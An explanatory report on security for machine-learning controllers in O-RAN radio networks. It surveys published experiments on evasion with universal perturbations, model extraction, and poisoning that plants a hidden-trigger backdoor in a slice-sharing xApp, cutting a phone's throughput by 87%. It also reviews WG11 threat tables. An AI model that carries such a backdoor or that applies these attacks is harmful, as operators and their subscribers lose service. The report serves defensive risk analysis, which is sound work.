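# Security specifications for AI in O-RAN: models, data, xApps and robustness testing

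## What is O-RAN, and where do learned controllers sit in it?

A mobile phone sends its data over a radio link to a nearby base station, which passes it to the operator's core network. The core checks subscriptions, tracks phones as they move and connects them to the internet. Everything between the phone and the core is the radio access network, or RAN: the antennas, the radio equipment, and the computers that decide, many times a second, which phone may use which piece of spectrum. O-RAN is an architecture for the RAN. It divides the base station into parts that different suppliers can make, fixes the interfaces between them, and adds two platforms for applications that adjust the network while it runs. Many of these applications are learned controllers, which use a trained model instead of hand-written rules to make decisions. They introduce weaknesses that encrypting the links does not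 remove.

O-RAN is appealing because older mobile networks tied operators to single suppliers. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026) traces this history from the first mobile networks, where each site had a radio unit and a baseband unit (the computer that processes the signal). When manufacturers moved the radio unit up the mast, they connected it to the baseband unit over a proprietary link, so an operator had to buy both from the same manufacturer. Later designs pooled the baseband units in central sites and then turned their functions into software on general hardware, but dependence on single suppliers remained a complaint. O-RAN, which dates from 2018, opens the interfaces between components. *Understanding O-RAN* (Polese, Bonati and colleagues, 2022) describes the result as disaggregated components connected by open interfaces and optimised by intelligent controllers.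 Operators can now install control applications from companies that make no radio equipment, which is the source of much of the security problem.

### The parts and what passes between them

ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) divides the base station into three units. The radio unit (O-RU) is at the antenna and handles the radio signal and the lowest layer of its processing. The distributed unit (O-DU) does the rest of the signal processing and contains the scheduler, which gives each phone its turn in cycles that can be shorter than 10 milliseconds. The central unit (O-CU) has a control half, which sets up connections and moves them from cell to cell, and a user half, which handles subscribers' data. Operators can run the O-DU and O-CU as software on the O-Cloud, a general computing platform, but the O-RU remains a physical device.

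Two RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs) sit above the base station. The Near-RT ("near real time") RIC hosts applications called xApps and acts within about 10 milliseconds to 1 second. The Non-RT RIC hosts rApps, acts over periods longer than a second, and is part of the Service Management and Orchestration layer. Four interfaces matter most in determining what data these applications can read and what they can control.

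| Interface | Connects | Carries |
|---|---|---|
| E2 | Near-RT RIC with O-DU and O-CU | Measurements upward; control actions and standing policies downward |
| A1 | Non-RT RIC with Near-RT RIC | Policies, enrichment information, management of machine-learning models |
| O1 | Management layer with every network function except the O-RU | Configuration, fault and performance data |
| R1 | rApps with the rest of the Non-RT RIC | The services and data that rApps use or offer |

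An A1 policy sets goals for the Near-RT RIC. It takes precedence over the stored configuration, but it is temporary and is lost when the Near-RT RIC restarts. ETSI's slicing architecture defines enrichment information broadly, as information that the management layer collects or derives from the network or from outside sources. An xApp may therefore act on data that the radio network did not measure.

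A single misbehaving xApp can also affect many cells, because each O-DU or O-CU connects over E2 to only one Near-RT RIC, while one Near-RT RIC can serve many of them. ETSI's architecture requires the base station to keep providing service if the Near-RT RIC fails, perhaps with less optimisation. This fallback does not help when a controller keeps sending well-formed but harmful commands, because the base station detects no failure.

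### Who writes the specifications, and what binds

In a specification, "shall" marks a normative requirement, which a product has to meet if its maker is to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a supplier may ignore and still conform. ETSI's drafting rules ban "must" except in direct quotation. According to the O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* (2026), version 15 of the Security Protocols Specification changed support for the public-key algorithm ssh-ed25519 and the message authentication code umac-128 from "shall" to "should". A product that supports neither now conforms on that point, which it did not before.

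Whether a statement is a requirement depends as much on the kind of document it appears in as on its verb. A technical specification contains requirements, while a technical report records a study of use cases, threats or candidate solutions. The O-RAN ALLIANCE, the industry body behind the architecture, had 157 specifications and reports by July 2026. Its security work group, WG11, issues its security requirements, protocols and tests as three technical specifications, and its threat model as a technical report. The Architecture Description lists the three specifications as normative references and the threat model as an informative one, which under ETSI's definition is not required for conformity. WG11 can therefore describe an attack on a learned controller in detail without obliging suppliers to address it, unless a specification includes a "shall" that requires them to.

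Four organisations share the work. 3GPP, the partnership of standards bodies that specifies 4G and 5G, defines the radio link to the phone and the older interfaces inside the base station, such as the one between O-DU and O-CU. The O-RAN ALLIANCE adds the RICs and interfaces such as E2, A1, O1 and R1, and its architecture has to stay consistent with 3GPP's. For example, both have a part in controlling slices, the virtual networks that share one physical network. 3GPP (2020) defines a data object, RRMPolicy, whose settings determine how much of the radio resources each slice gets, and O-RAN supplies an application that changes those settings.

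ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, republishes O-RAN documents after one of its technical committees has approved them. It takes them "as is" and gives no warranty of their accuracy or completeness. Its editions also lag behind the O-RAN ALLIANCE's. ETSI published version 14 of the Architecture Description in March 2026, and by July the ALLIANCE had reached version 17. ATIS, a North American standards body, has also published WG11's four main security documents, and TTA, a South Korean one, has signed an agreement to adopt the O-RAN standards.

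The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, runs the Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS). NESAS audits suppliers and has their products tested against a security assurance specification (SCAS), a set of requirements and test cases for one type of product. WG11 reports that the O-RAN ALLIANCE set up a security assurance programme with NESAS in 2025. The first O-RAN SCAS appeared in July 2026 and covers the O-RU, which hosts no xApps. WG11's plan for 2026 also includes the O-DU and the management layer, but not the Near-RT RIC.

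### One trip round the control loop

An xApp's decision cycle begins and ends in the base station. The cycle usually combines two of the services ETSI (2024) defines for E2, REPORT and CONTROL. It runs as follows for an xApp that divides a cell's capacity.

1. The Near-RT RIC sends the O-DU a subscription. This names the measurements it wants and the event that should trigger a report, for instance the end of a fixed period.
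2. The O-DU goes on scheduling phones and keeps count of bytes delivered, bytes waiting and packets sent. Such figures are key performance measurements, or KPMs.
3. The trigger event occurs. The O-DU sends the figures in an indication message and carries on without waiting for an answer.
4. The Near-RT RIC gives the figures to the xApp, whose model computes a new division of the cell.
5. The Near-RT RIC sends the new division to the O-DU in a control request.
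6. The O-DU validates the request and applies it, then returns an acknowledgement if the RIC wants one. If it cannot comply, it returns a failure message with the cause.
7. The scheduler works within the new division, and the next report carries the consequences back to the xApp.

E2 has to support this exchange at delays from 10 milliseconds to 1 second. Any check on the incoming figures or the outgoing command has to fit within that delay, which leaves little time for checks at the lower end. IPsec, a standard protocol for encrypting and authenticating traffic, protects the messages in transit. It can't ensure that the figures were right when the O-DU sent them, and the xApp may have no second source to compare them with.

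ETSI also defines other ways to act. With INSERT, the base station suspends a procedure, reports to the Near-RT RIC and waits for instructions. If none arrive before a timer expires, it continues or abandons the procedure, as the subscription specifies. With POLICY, the RIC installs a rule in the base station, which applies it at each trigger event without further instructions. A bad decision delivered as a policy would therefore keep having effects long after the message was sent. QUERY fetches information on request.

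The slower loop passes through the management layer. ETSI's *Non-RT RIC & A1/R1 interface* (2025) includes a use case for sharing radio resources among slices at this speed. In this use case, the Non-RT RIC calculates each slice's initial portion from signal quality and data volume, then monitors usage and throughput and adjusts the portion over O1, through the 3GPP settings. Where both RICs work on the same problem, the slower loop has to be much slower than the faster one, or the two may never settle. The Architecture Description sets this condition but gives no ratio.

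### An xApp that divides a cell among three slices

Slice sharing is the most convenient case for studying learned controllers because several research groups have built nearly the same xApp. 3GPP has standardised four service types for slices, and the research mostly uses three. Enhanced mobile broadband (eMBB) serves video and other heavy traffic. Ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC) serves uses such as vehicles, where late data may be useless. Massive machine-type communication (mMTC) serves large numbers of sensors and similar devices. All three share one pool of physical resource blocks, the small units of frequency and time that a base station allocates, and a block given to one slice is unavailable to the others.

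The method is reinforcement learning, which Kirana and colleagues call the preferred form of machine learning in O-RAN. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based xApps in O-RAN* (Tsampazi, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) gives a complete design that is a good example, though no longer recent. The cell in that study had 50 resource blocks and six phones, two per slice.

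The inputs are three KPMs: throughput, queue length (bytes waiting in the transmission buffer) and load, which they count in packets sent. A small neural network first compresses ten successive readings of the three KPMs into three numbers. The action is a division of the blocks: so many for eMBB, so many for URLLC, so many for mMTC. The reward at each step is a weighted sum, which in words comes to

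reward = w₁ × (eMBB throughput) + w₂ × (mMTC packets sent) − w₃ × (URLLC bytes waiting)

The queue is a proxy for delay, because a base station cannot measure how long a packet takes to reach the receiving application. Training maximises the sum of these rewards over time, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step it lies in the future. A reward ten steps ahead keeps about 90% of its weight when γ is 0.99, but only about 0.1% when γ is 0.5. Tsampazi and colleagues trained the model offline on a public dataset from 89 hours of experiments, then installed it on a Near-RT RIC connected to Colosseum, a large radio network emulator.

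Their median results show how much two legitimate designs can differ. A controller with γ at 0.5 that divided the resource blocks and chose the scheduling method gave the eMBB slice 4.168 Mbps and the mMTC slice 16 packets. One with γ at 0.99 that only divided the blocks gave 3.636 Mbps and 37 packets. Both used the same reward weights and neither was under attack, yet the second gave the mMTC slice more than twice as many packets and the eMBB slice 13% less throughput. Poor service in one slice is therefore weak evidence of tampering, and judging whether a controller has gone wrong requires service targets fixed beforehand.

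Other groups keep the same basic design but change the reward. *PACIFISTA* (2024), a study of conflicts between applications, uses learned xApps with the same three inputs and the same three aims. *REAL* (Barker, Dorcheh and colleagues, 2025) scores each slice by how far it falls short of a target, from 0 down to −1. Its delay target for URLLC was 500 milliseconds, which is very relaxed for a low-latency service and probably reflects the limits of the testbed. An average delay of 750 milliseconds scores −0.5, and anything from one second upward scores −1. The floor keeps training stable, but it also means that a ten-second delay is penalized no more than a one-second delay. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more recent controller that takes separate measurements for each of 9 to 14 phones. Besides the reward, it reports the share of phones that miss their throughput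 or delay targets, which is closer than the reward to what an operator has promised its customers.

Barker and colleagues' xApp also differs in when it learns. It learns online, updating its model from KPMs collected every 500 milliseconds while it controls a simulated network, whereas a model trained offline stays fixed once installed. False reports can mislead a fixed model only while they last, but an online learner may learn from them and remain misled after they stop.

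It is hard to establish from public sources how many operators let a learned xApp or rApp act on live traffic in 2026. WG11 interprets an early 2025 poll of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's operator members as showing a shift from evaluating the architecture to deploying it, but none of the six security priorities from that poll concerns AI. The published controllers come from laboratories. Barker and colleagues ran theirs on a single PC, where no more than three phones could transmit at once. Intel's *Network Slicing Radio Resource Management*, a supplier's reference implementation, runs against a simulator with one cell and one phone; its xApp predicts the data rate a slice will need and then calculates the number of blocks. Kirana and colleagues still count scalability, latency and the variety of equipment among the main obstacles to reliable deployment. Meanwhile, the R1 documents of July 2026 prepare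 for wider use by extending the data models for training and deploying machine-learning models and adding a use case for storing them. It seems fair to say that O-RAN is built to accommodate learned control and that operators may be starting to adopt it. The lack of public reports is weak evidence that they are not using it, because an operator has little reason to announce which algorithm divides its cells' capacity.

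### Four kinds of attack on the slice-sharing xApp

*Evasion* means altering a model's inputs while it is in use so that it makes a wrong decision. For example, an attacker who can change the reports might understate the URLLC queue. The xApp, acting as it was trained to, would then move blocks to the eMBB slice while urgent packets pile up.

*Poisoning* means corrupting the training data, or the model itself, so that the model behaves wrongly. An attacker with access to the stored measurements could shorten the URLLC queue lengths in records where that slice had received few blocks. A model trained on those records would learn that few blocks are enough, and would later give the slice too few even when the reports it received were accurate.

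A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The xApp might divide the cell sensibly in every ordinary situation but give all 50 blocks to mMTC whenever the three reported figures form one unusual combination. An acceptance test that didn't include that combination would not detect the backdoor. An attacker could plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, and a supplier or an intruder could also build one directly into the model file.

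*Model extraction* means copying a model by observing its inputs and outputs. Another application on the same platform that can read both the KPMs and the resulting divisions can collect enough pairs to train an imitation. Service in the cell does not suffer at first, but the supplier loses the value of its model, and the attacker gains a private copy on which to test evasion attacks until one works.

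## What have attacks on learned controllers shown?

Researchers have made learned controllers fail in laboratories and emulators, in one case cutting a phone's throughput by 87%. Each time, they assumed the attacker already had some form of access, such as the right to change stored measurements or control over a model's training. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how much harm an attacker could do with that access, but much weaker evidence of how likely anyone is to get it.

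### A malicious application beside its target

*Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) combines model extraction with evasion and tests the combined attack on both RICs. The attacker is a malicious application that runs on the same platform as the honest application it targets. "Black-box" means that the attacker cannot look inside the target's model. In slides on the work, Gajjar and colleagues add that the attacker also cannot see the training data or send the target its own queries. It can observe the target's inputs and outputs, and alter the inputs before the target uses them.

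On the Near-RT RIC, both abilities depend on the Shared Data Layer, a database where xApps store and read measurements. An xApp needs permission to use it. Gajjar and colleagues assume that an operator has given an xApp more permission than it needs, for instance the right to write measurements that it only needs to read.

The malicious application trains a substitute model on what it observes and uses that model to find input changes that cause a wrong decision. Changes that mislead one model often mislead another that does the same task, so the attacker applies them to the target's real inputs.

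An xApp's control loop allows one second at most, but even the quickest of the four methods the researchers tried took 1.4 seconds to compute a new disturbance for a single input with one substitute and 4 seconds with another. At those speeds, 64.5% and 87.5% of the inputs, respectively, would have reached the xApp unaltered. The researchers therefore used a *universal* disturbance, a single pattern that misleads the model on most of the inputs to which the attacker adds it. The attacker computes it beforehand, and adding it takes almost no time. Faster hardware would presumably shorten the calculation for single inputs too, so an operator should not count on the delay as protection.

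#### The interference xApp

The target on the Near-RT RIC was an xApp that detects interference on the link from phone to base station. Its main version checks spectrograms, which are pictures of a signal's strength across frequency and time, for interference. Gajjar and colleagues ran it on a small over-the-air network with a base station, a phone, a jammer and the O-RAN Software Community's open-source Near-RT RIC software. A simplified interface replaced E2.

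The researchers tried several standard image-recognition networks as substitutes for the target model. The large DenseNet gave the same answer as the target on 99.6% of spectrograms, and the smaller MobileNet did so on 82.8%. The table gives the target's accuracy under attack, and ε is the most the attacker may change any one input value. The reported distances are consistent with inputs scaled from 0 to 1, so an ε of 0.5 would let a value change by half its range.

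| Limit ε | Fresh disturbance per input (DenseNet) | Universal disturbance (DenseNet) | Universal disturbance (MobileNet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 91.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 87.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| 0.2 | 66.2% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
| 0.3 | 39.8% | 74.5% | 84.7% |
| 0.5 | 22.1% | 37.3% | 59.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, because the two answers are equally common. The universal disturbance from DenseNet pushed the xApp's score below 50% only at the largest limit, and it had almost no effect at 0.1. This weakens the idea that a tiny, invisible change can defeat the xApp, at least when the attacker has to prepare the change in advance.

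However, the limit ε overstates how much a universal disturbance changes the input, because most values change by less than ε. Across the four substitutes whose design differed from the target's, universal disturbances at ε = 0.5 moved the input an average distance of 0.152 and reduced the xApp's accuracy to about 61%. Fresh disturbances at ε = 0.2 moved it farther, by an average of 0.194, and reduced accuracy to about 65%. For a given amount of change to the input, universal disturbances therefore reduced accuracy slightly more than fresh ones.

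The attack was almost as effective without knowledge of the model. Chiejina and colleagues had attacked the same xApp in 2024 with full knowledge of its model, and Gajjar and colleagues matched that attack's performance with a difference in ε of only 0.09. Gajjar and colleagues also attacked a second version of the xApp, which uses four KPMs instead of spectrograms: signal quality, throughput, the share of data blocks that arrive with errors, and the modulation and coding scheme (how densely the transmitter packs data and how much error correction it adds). This version was 97.9% accurate before the attack, and a substitute model trained on 1,455 observations matched its output 97.7% of the time. A universal disturbance again succeeded with a small average change.

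The attacks affected the network through the modulation and coding scheme. When the xApp reports interference, the base station adapts the scheme to the conditions. Under attack, the xApp missed the interference and the base station kept a fixed scheme, so more blocks arrived with errors and throughput fell. Gajjar and colleagues present these results as distribution curves and do not give a percentage for the loss. The fresh-disturbance attack did less damage because it was often too late and the xApp sometimes decided correctly.

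The test may understate what the attacker could achieve. The researchers prepared the universal disturbance with MobileNet, although DenseNet's was stronger, because DenseNet had been too slow for the fresh-disturbance attack. That slowness matters less for a universal disturbance, which needs no calculation at the moment of use. On the other hand, the test network included a jammer. Disabling an interference detector does most of its harm when interference is present, so this attacker needs either a nearby transmitter or interference from another source.

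#### The power-saving rApp

The target on the Non-RT RIC is an rApp that saves electricity by switching off cells when demand is low. Each sector has one coverage cell, which serves the whole sector, and two smaller capacity cells for busy periods. The rApp's model takes as input the share of resource blocks in use in these cells and their neighbours, and outputs one of six actions, which switch one or both capacity cells on or off. Gajjar and colleagues trained and attacked the model on 40 days of data from a real city network, recorded every 15 minutes.

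Here the attacker tries to cause one particular wrong decision. With MobileNet as the substitute model and ε = 0.5, the universal disturbance produced the chosen decision in 68.8% of attempts and a wrong decision of any kind in 90.0%. At ε = 0.1, these rates were 14.6% and 25.2%. When the substitute had the same design as the target, they reached 78.6% and 95.3% at the largest ε.

Copies that matched the rApp more closely did not reliably produce more effective attacks. DenseNet agreed with the rApp on 99.4% of ordinary inputs, nearly as often as MobileNet, but at ε = 0.5 its attacks produced the chosen decision in only 32.4% of attempts. A single-layer network agreed with the rApp on only 84.5% of inputs, yet its attacks succeeded in 32.7% of attempts. A supplier therefore can't judge how exposed its model is by measuring how closely outsiders can copy its behaviour on ordinary inputs.

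Time matters less on this RIC, but it still limits the scale of an attack. Preparing fresh disturbances for 500 inputs took 29.75 minutes, or about 3.6 seconds each. An attacker could therefore prepare about 250 in 15 minutes, which may be enough for a town but is far too few for a network with thousands of cells. The universal disturbance avoids this limit because the same one is applied to every input.

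The researchers measured the effect on service using RICtest, a commercial emulator from the test-equipment maker Keysight, with three coverage cells and six capacity cells. The attack made the rApp switch off two capacity cells at peak hours. Their users moved to the coverage cell, which already had users, and download throughput dropped suddenly. The researchers again show the drop in a graph without giving a percentage. Two common defences forced the attacker to use larger disturbances but did not stop either attack.

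### A poisoned xApp with a hidden trigger

Lacava, Maxenti and colleagues (2025), in *How to Poison an xApp*, put a backdoor into a slice-sharing xApp trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker controls the training, and could be a company that sells the trained xApp through a marketplace or an intruder in that company's systems. The operator installs the xApp without knowing about the backdoor.

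The researchers trained the model on 73 hours of data from the Colosseum radio network emulator, covering seven base stations and 42 phones and aggregated every 250 milliseconds. The model could choose among 21 ways to divide 50 resource blocks, and its reward was the ratio of blocks granted to blocks requested. The attacker aimed to make the model give the eMBB slice three blocks, the smallest share in any of the 21 divisions.

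During training, the attacker inserts the trigger into some observations and raises the reward for choosing the attacker's action when the trigger is present. Lacava and colleagues compared two published methods. TrojDRL changes the reward by a fixed amount, while SleeperNets adjusts the rewards after a training episode ends, based on how the episode went. The success rate is how often the trigger produces the attacker's action. Each figure below covers two triggers.

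| Share of observations the attacker may poison | TrojDRL | SleeperNets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 0.6% | about 3% |
| 1% | 0.3–0.5% | 90–91% |
| 10% | about 0.4% | 91–92% |
| 25% | 0.3–0.4% | 1–2% |

TrojDRL failed throughout, so a backdoor method that works on other learning problems may not work here. SleeperNets succeeded when 1% of observations were poisoned but failed at 25%. Lacava and colleagues are unsure why. One of their explanations is that the model learned to choose the attacker's action whether or not the trigger was present. Such a model would serve customers badly from the first day, so an operator would be unlikely to accept it.

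A simple range check on inputs would catch only one of the two triggers compared. That trigger used impossible figures, such as a negative throughput. The other worked equally well, but it combined a number of connected phones with a power reading, both within their normal ranges. Neither of those two values occurred in the clean data, though, so a specification that also required a check for values absent from training might have caught this trigger too.

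Lacava and colleagues then installed a poisoned xApp on a Near-RT RIC and let it control an emulated network with one phone in the eMBB slice. For about 21 seconds, the xApp gave the slice around 30 blocks on average. When the trigger appeared, the allocation fell to three blocks and the phone's throughput fell by 87% on average, far more than the difference between Tsampazi and colleagues' two legitimate designs. The allocation occasionally jumped back up because roughly one trigger in eleven had no effect.

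The phone's queue of waiting data also shrank by half during the attack, because less data was arriving. The traffic used TCP, an internet protocol that slows the sender down when the connection gets worse. An operator who took short queues as a sign of good service would have seen an improvement while the customer's download nearly stopped, so queue length is a poor alarm on its own.

The experiment's design limits how far the result extends. The 87% comes from one phone, and the damage depended on the length of the action list, since a controller whose smallest option was ten blocks could not have done as much harm. The researchers also removed the stage that compresses the KPMs before they reach the model, to make the trigger's influence easier to trace. Tsampazi and colleagues' design includes that stage, which might weaken a trigger or leave it intact.

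Lacava and colleagues did not test an attacker who can alter the training environment's data but not the model itself. They consider this attacker unlikely because O-RAN requires models to train offline before deployment and limits online training to fine-tuning. That reasoning applies less well to an xApp that keeps learning on the network, such as Barker and colleagues' controller.

### Two earlier analyses of traffic steering

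The idea that a phone alone could mislead an O-RAN model goes back to *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (Habler, Bitton and colleagues, 2022). Its example is traffic steering, in which a group of xApps decides which cell should serve each phone. One xApp collects measurements, another flags phones with unusually poor service, and others predict what service each flagged phone would get from other cells and decide whether to move it.

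The attacker in this scenario owns a phone with an excellent signal and wants the network to rate it as poor. A successful attack would trigger false alarms and needless moves between cells, which use up network resources. The attacker knows what traffic steering is for, can change how the phone behaves, and can see which cell serves it.

The experiment was much narrower than the scenario. The O-RAN Software Community's release at the time lacked one of the xApps and ran only on stored data, so Habler and colleagues attacked only one component, a classifier that rates signals as excellent, good, average or poor. They trained it on simulated data. Starting from one poor and one excellent signal, they found a signal that the classifier rated poor even though it was excellent by thresholds that experts had set. They showed only this one case and did not measure any effect on a network.

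The experiment also tested a different attacker from the one the paper describes. The search started from signals in the training set and changed the classifier's input figures directly. A real phone would have to produce those figures through its radio behaviour, and some of them, such as the load on the whole cell, depend mostly on other people's phones. The experiment shows that the classifier had a weakness, but not that a phone could exploit it.

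The more durable part of the 2022 work is its method for assessing risk. An analyst lists the possible attackers and what each can access and knows, then works out which attacks those capabilities allow. Habler and colleagues distinguish six kinds of attacker, from the owner of a phone to the supplier of the hardware, and thirteen families of attack. In their scheme, a phone's owner can shape the data the phone sends and observe decisions, while a hardware supplier could reach the training data, the model's settings and its confidence scores. The researchers also built a tool that applies the method to a given use case, so an operator can rank the threats and plan countermeasures.

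By 2024 attention had moved from phones to neighbouring applications. In *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC*, Dayaratne, Vo and colleagues (2024) argue that a malicious xApp costs an attacker less than a fake base station or a jammer. If it could read and write the Shared Data Layer and send commands over E2, they say, it could copy the traffic steering model, corrupt its data, or find out whether a particular person's records were in the training set, which might reveal something about that person's location or habits. They analyse these possible attacks but do not test them experimentally.

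Several of the listed attacks do not involve machine learning. The malicious xApp could flood the service that carries messages between xApps, or forge the tables that direct those messages. Research on evasion therefore needs to account for why an attacker who can already send commands to the base station would fool a model instead. The best explanation is probably that the attacker may have write access to data but no control rights, or may want the harmful command to come from a trusted application, where an investigator is less likely to suspect an attack.

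### How realistic is the access?

The table compares what each attacker needed.

| Study and target | Neighbouring application | Write access to stored data | Control of training | A radio | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gajjar and colleagues, interference xApp | Yes | Yes | No | A jammer, unless interference is already present | Laboratory radio network |
| Gajjar and colleagues, power-saving rApp | Yes | Yes | No | No | Real traffic data and an emulator |
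| Lacava and colleagues, slice-sharing xApp | Not necessarily | To deliver the trigger, unless the attacker alters reports on E2 | Yes | No | Emulator |
| Habler and colleagues, signal classifier | No | No | No | One phone, in the scenario | Simulated data, offline |
| Dayaratne and colleagues, traffic steering | Yes | Yes, and commands over E2 | No | No | Not tested |

The attack that needs the least access, just a phone, has the weakest evidence. All the attacks with measured effects on a network require the attacker to get inside the platform or the supply chain first, a step the researchers assumed but did not carry out.

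The assumption is plausible. Dayaratne and colleagues cite a WG11 study that noted a lack of authentication or authorisation for the Near-RT RIC's databases. WG11 has since updated its requirements, and Gajjar and colleagues describe a rule that the Near-RT RIC must authenticate xApps before giving them access to the Shared Data Layer. However, authentication establishes an application's identity, so a malicious xApp that an operator has installed would pass. Protection then depends on how narrowly the operator has set its permissions.

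Gajjar and colleagues cite breaches at telecoms companies as evidence that bad configuration is a realistic threat. In one, a misconfiguration at Virgin Media O2 in Britain exposed the locations of customers' phones. None of these incidents involved a RIC. They show that operators make configuration mistakes, but not how often an operator would give an xApp write access that it doesn't need.

Both groups also compare xApps with smartphone apps, because malicious smartphone apps regularly get past the checks of the big app stores. The comparison seems too pessimistic for now if operators buy a handful of xApps under contract from suppliers they know. It would become more apt if open marketplaces for xApps grew. Even with a known supplier, an intruder could tamper with the product before delivery, and Lacava and colleagues assume an attacker in this position.

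### Classifiers, controllers and live networks

Most of the measured attacks are against classifiers, whose errors an experimenter can count because each answer is right or wrong. The slice-sharing xApp is a closed-loop controller, so its decisions affect its own later inputs. If false figures lead it to starve the URLLC slice, the next accurate report will show a longer queue and the controller may correct itself, but if the false figures continue, the error may persist or grow. An operator can't predict which will happen from accuracy on single inputs.

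Gajjar and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. They describe two 2024 studies in which Ergu and colleagues, with full knowledge of the model, attacked learned resource allocation with false signal measurements and reduced users' data rates. Lacava and colleagues tested a reinforcement learner in a running loop, but their attack used a backdoor that they had trained into it. None of these experiments tests black-box evasion against a slice-sharing controller in a running network, which would most closely match an attack by a malicious neighbour on the xApps that researchers most often build.

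The number of papers on a component is a poor guide to its risk. In *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026) count 32 attacks in 18 papers, 25 of which concern the Near-RT RIC or its xApps. They attribute this mainly to the open-source software and documented testbeds that make the Near-RT RIC easy to study. The O-RAN threat model has 75 entries for the Non-RT RIC and 77 for the Near-RT RIC, but only one experimental paper in their collection covers the Non-RT RIC. They advise academics to move away from "redundant ML adversarial examples" and towards neglected parts such as the O-DU.

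Their advice makes sense for research that repeats a known attack on another classifier, but it is less persuasive for closed-loop controllers, where basic measurements are still missing. Their count also matters to operators because it includes 27 catalogued vulnerabilities in O-RAN software. Ordinary flaws like these could give an attacker the access that researchers assume in experiments on learned models.

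None of these works reports an attack on a learned controller that was steering an operator's live traffic. The "live" deployment that Lacava and colleagues describe ran on Colosseum and served no customers. They note that researchers cannot use production networks for such tests, because any loss of performance would affect subscribers. Experimental papers are also a poor source of evidence about real incidents. An operator might not publish an attack or even recognise it, since valid commands from an approved application could easily look like the output of a badly tuned model.

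## What do the O-RAN specifications already require of AI?

WG11 wrote the first AI requirements in O-RAN's security specifications in 2024. By February 2026 the requirements covered 14 subjects, from protecting the model file to training the model on deliberately altered inputs. WG11's threat list also includes evasion, poisoning, backdoors and model extraction. Verification is much less developed. Most of the requirements, as WG11 summarises them, specify a technique but no result for a tester to check, and none of the tests that WG11 mentions in its yearly security updates is specific to a learned model.

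Those updates reduce each AI requirement to a short phrase, without its identifier, its verb or any conditions. Readers can therefore tell from WG11's summary which subjects the requirements cover, but not exactly what a supplier has to do to meet them.

### How a threat becomes a test

WG11 divides its work among four documents. The O-RAN ALLIANCE listed the earlier versions below in its March 2025 security update (O-RAN ALLIANCE, 2025) and the later ones in its next update.

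| Document | Kind | Purpose | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment | Report | Describes threats and rates them | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Security Requirements and Controls | Specification | Sets what products have to achieve | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Security Protocols | Specification | Sets how products use protocols such as TLS | 11.0 | 14.0 |
| Security Tests | Specification | Gives test cases | 9.0 | 12.0 |

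Version 5.0 of the O-RAN ALLIANCE's threat model, *O-RAN Security Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment* (2025), includes the AI threats that WG11 added in 2024. WG11 changed the document from a specification to a report, and the security principles in it use "should".

WG11's method comes from ISO 27005, an international standard for managing information security risk. WG11 lists the assets that need protection, the threats to them and the weaknesses an attacker could use, then rates each threat. The options are then to reduce the risk with a control, stop the activity that causes it, share it with another party such as an insurer, or accept it. To reduce a risk, WG11 starts from a general principle such as access control and refines it into requirements and controls. The test specification gives testers a way to check them.

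Tampering with application software illustrates the path from a threat to requirements to a test. In threat T-IMG-01, an attacker inserts malicious code into a software image, and the code later runs on the live network. WG11's risk table links this threat to 15 numbered requirements and four controls for protecting software packages. WG11's summary of mandatory requirements includes two that apply to this attack. The vendor must sign the application, and the management layer must validate the signature. A tester can alter a signed package and check whether the management layer rejects it.

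In version 5.0, WG11's risk table has a column for the requirements that already reduce each risk, and that column is empty for every AI threat. For two of these threats, WG11 explains that the O-RAN ALLIANCE had not yet specified security for training data, trained models or their predictions. Yet its March 2025 update reports that it had added AI requirements during 2024.

The risk table was most likely out of date. WG11 also rates attacks on A1 as High on the grounds that the interface had no security measures, but the March 2025 update lists encryption, mutual authentication and authorisation for it. WG11 planned to revise the risk analysis in 2026 to reflect newer requirements. Until it does, an empty column in the table is poor evidence that a requirement is missing.

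### Where the AI threats came from

WG11's AI team began with the 2023 list of the top ten machine-learning security risks from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, and a 2021 report on securing machine-learning algorithms from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. WG11 reports that the analysis added 39 threats to the threat model, bringing the total to more than 160. Version 5.0 has 37 entries with AI identifiers, and WG11 does not explain the difference.

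| Group | What the attacker does | Entries | High risk | Medium risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | Alters training samples, labels or test inputs, or queries the model for confidential data | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Data poisoning | Injects false training data | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether particular records were in the training data | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Model stealing | Copies the model and exploits the copy | 3 | 0 | 3 |
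| Model inversion | Reconstructs training data from the model | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Supply chain | Corrupts data, models, hardware, libraries or maintenance interfaces | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Output integrity | Changes the model's answers | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Model poisoning | Alters the model's parameters or code | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Model skewing | Biases the model through training data or feedback | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Transfer learning | Attacks a model from which others derive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
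| Energy and latency | Learns from power use and timing, or overloads the system | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Evasion | Alters inputs while the model is in use | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These threats come from general AI security. One entry warns of misclassification in self-driving cars and healthcare, neither of which an xApp controls. Few entries describe harm to a radio network. The clearest exception is T-AIML-OI-02, in which an attacker manipulates a traffic steering model's output to worsen service for one subscriber or a group.

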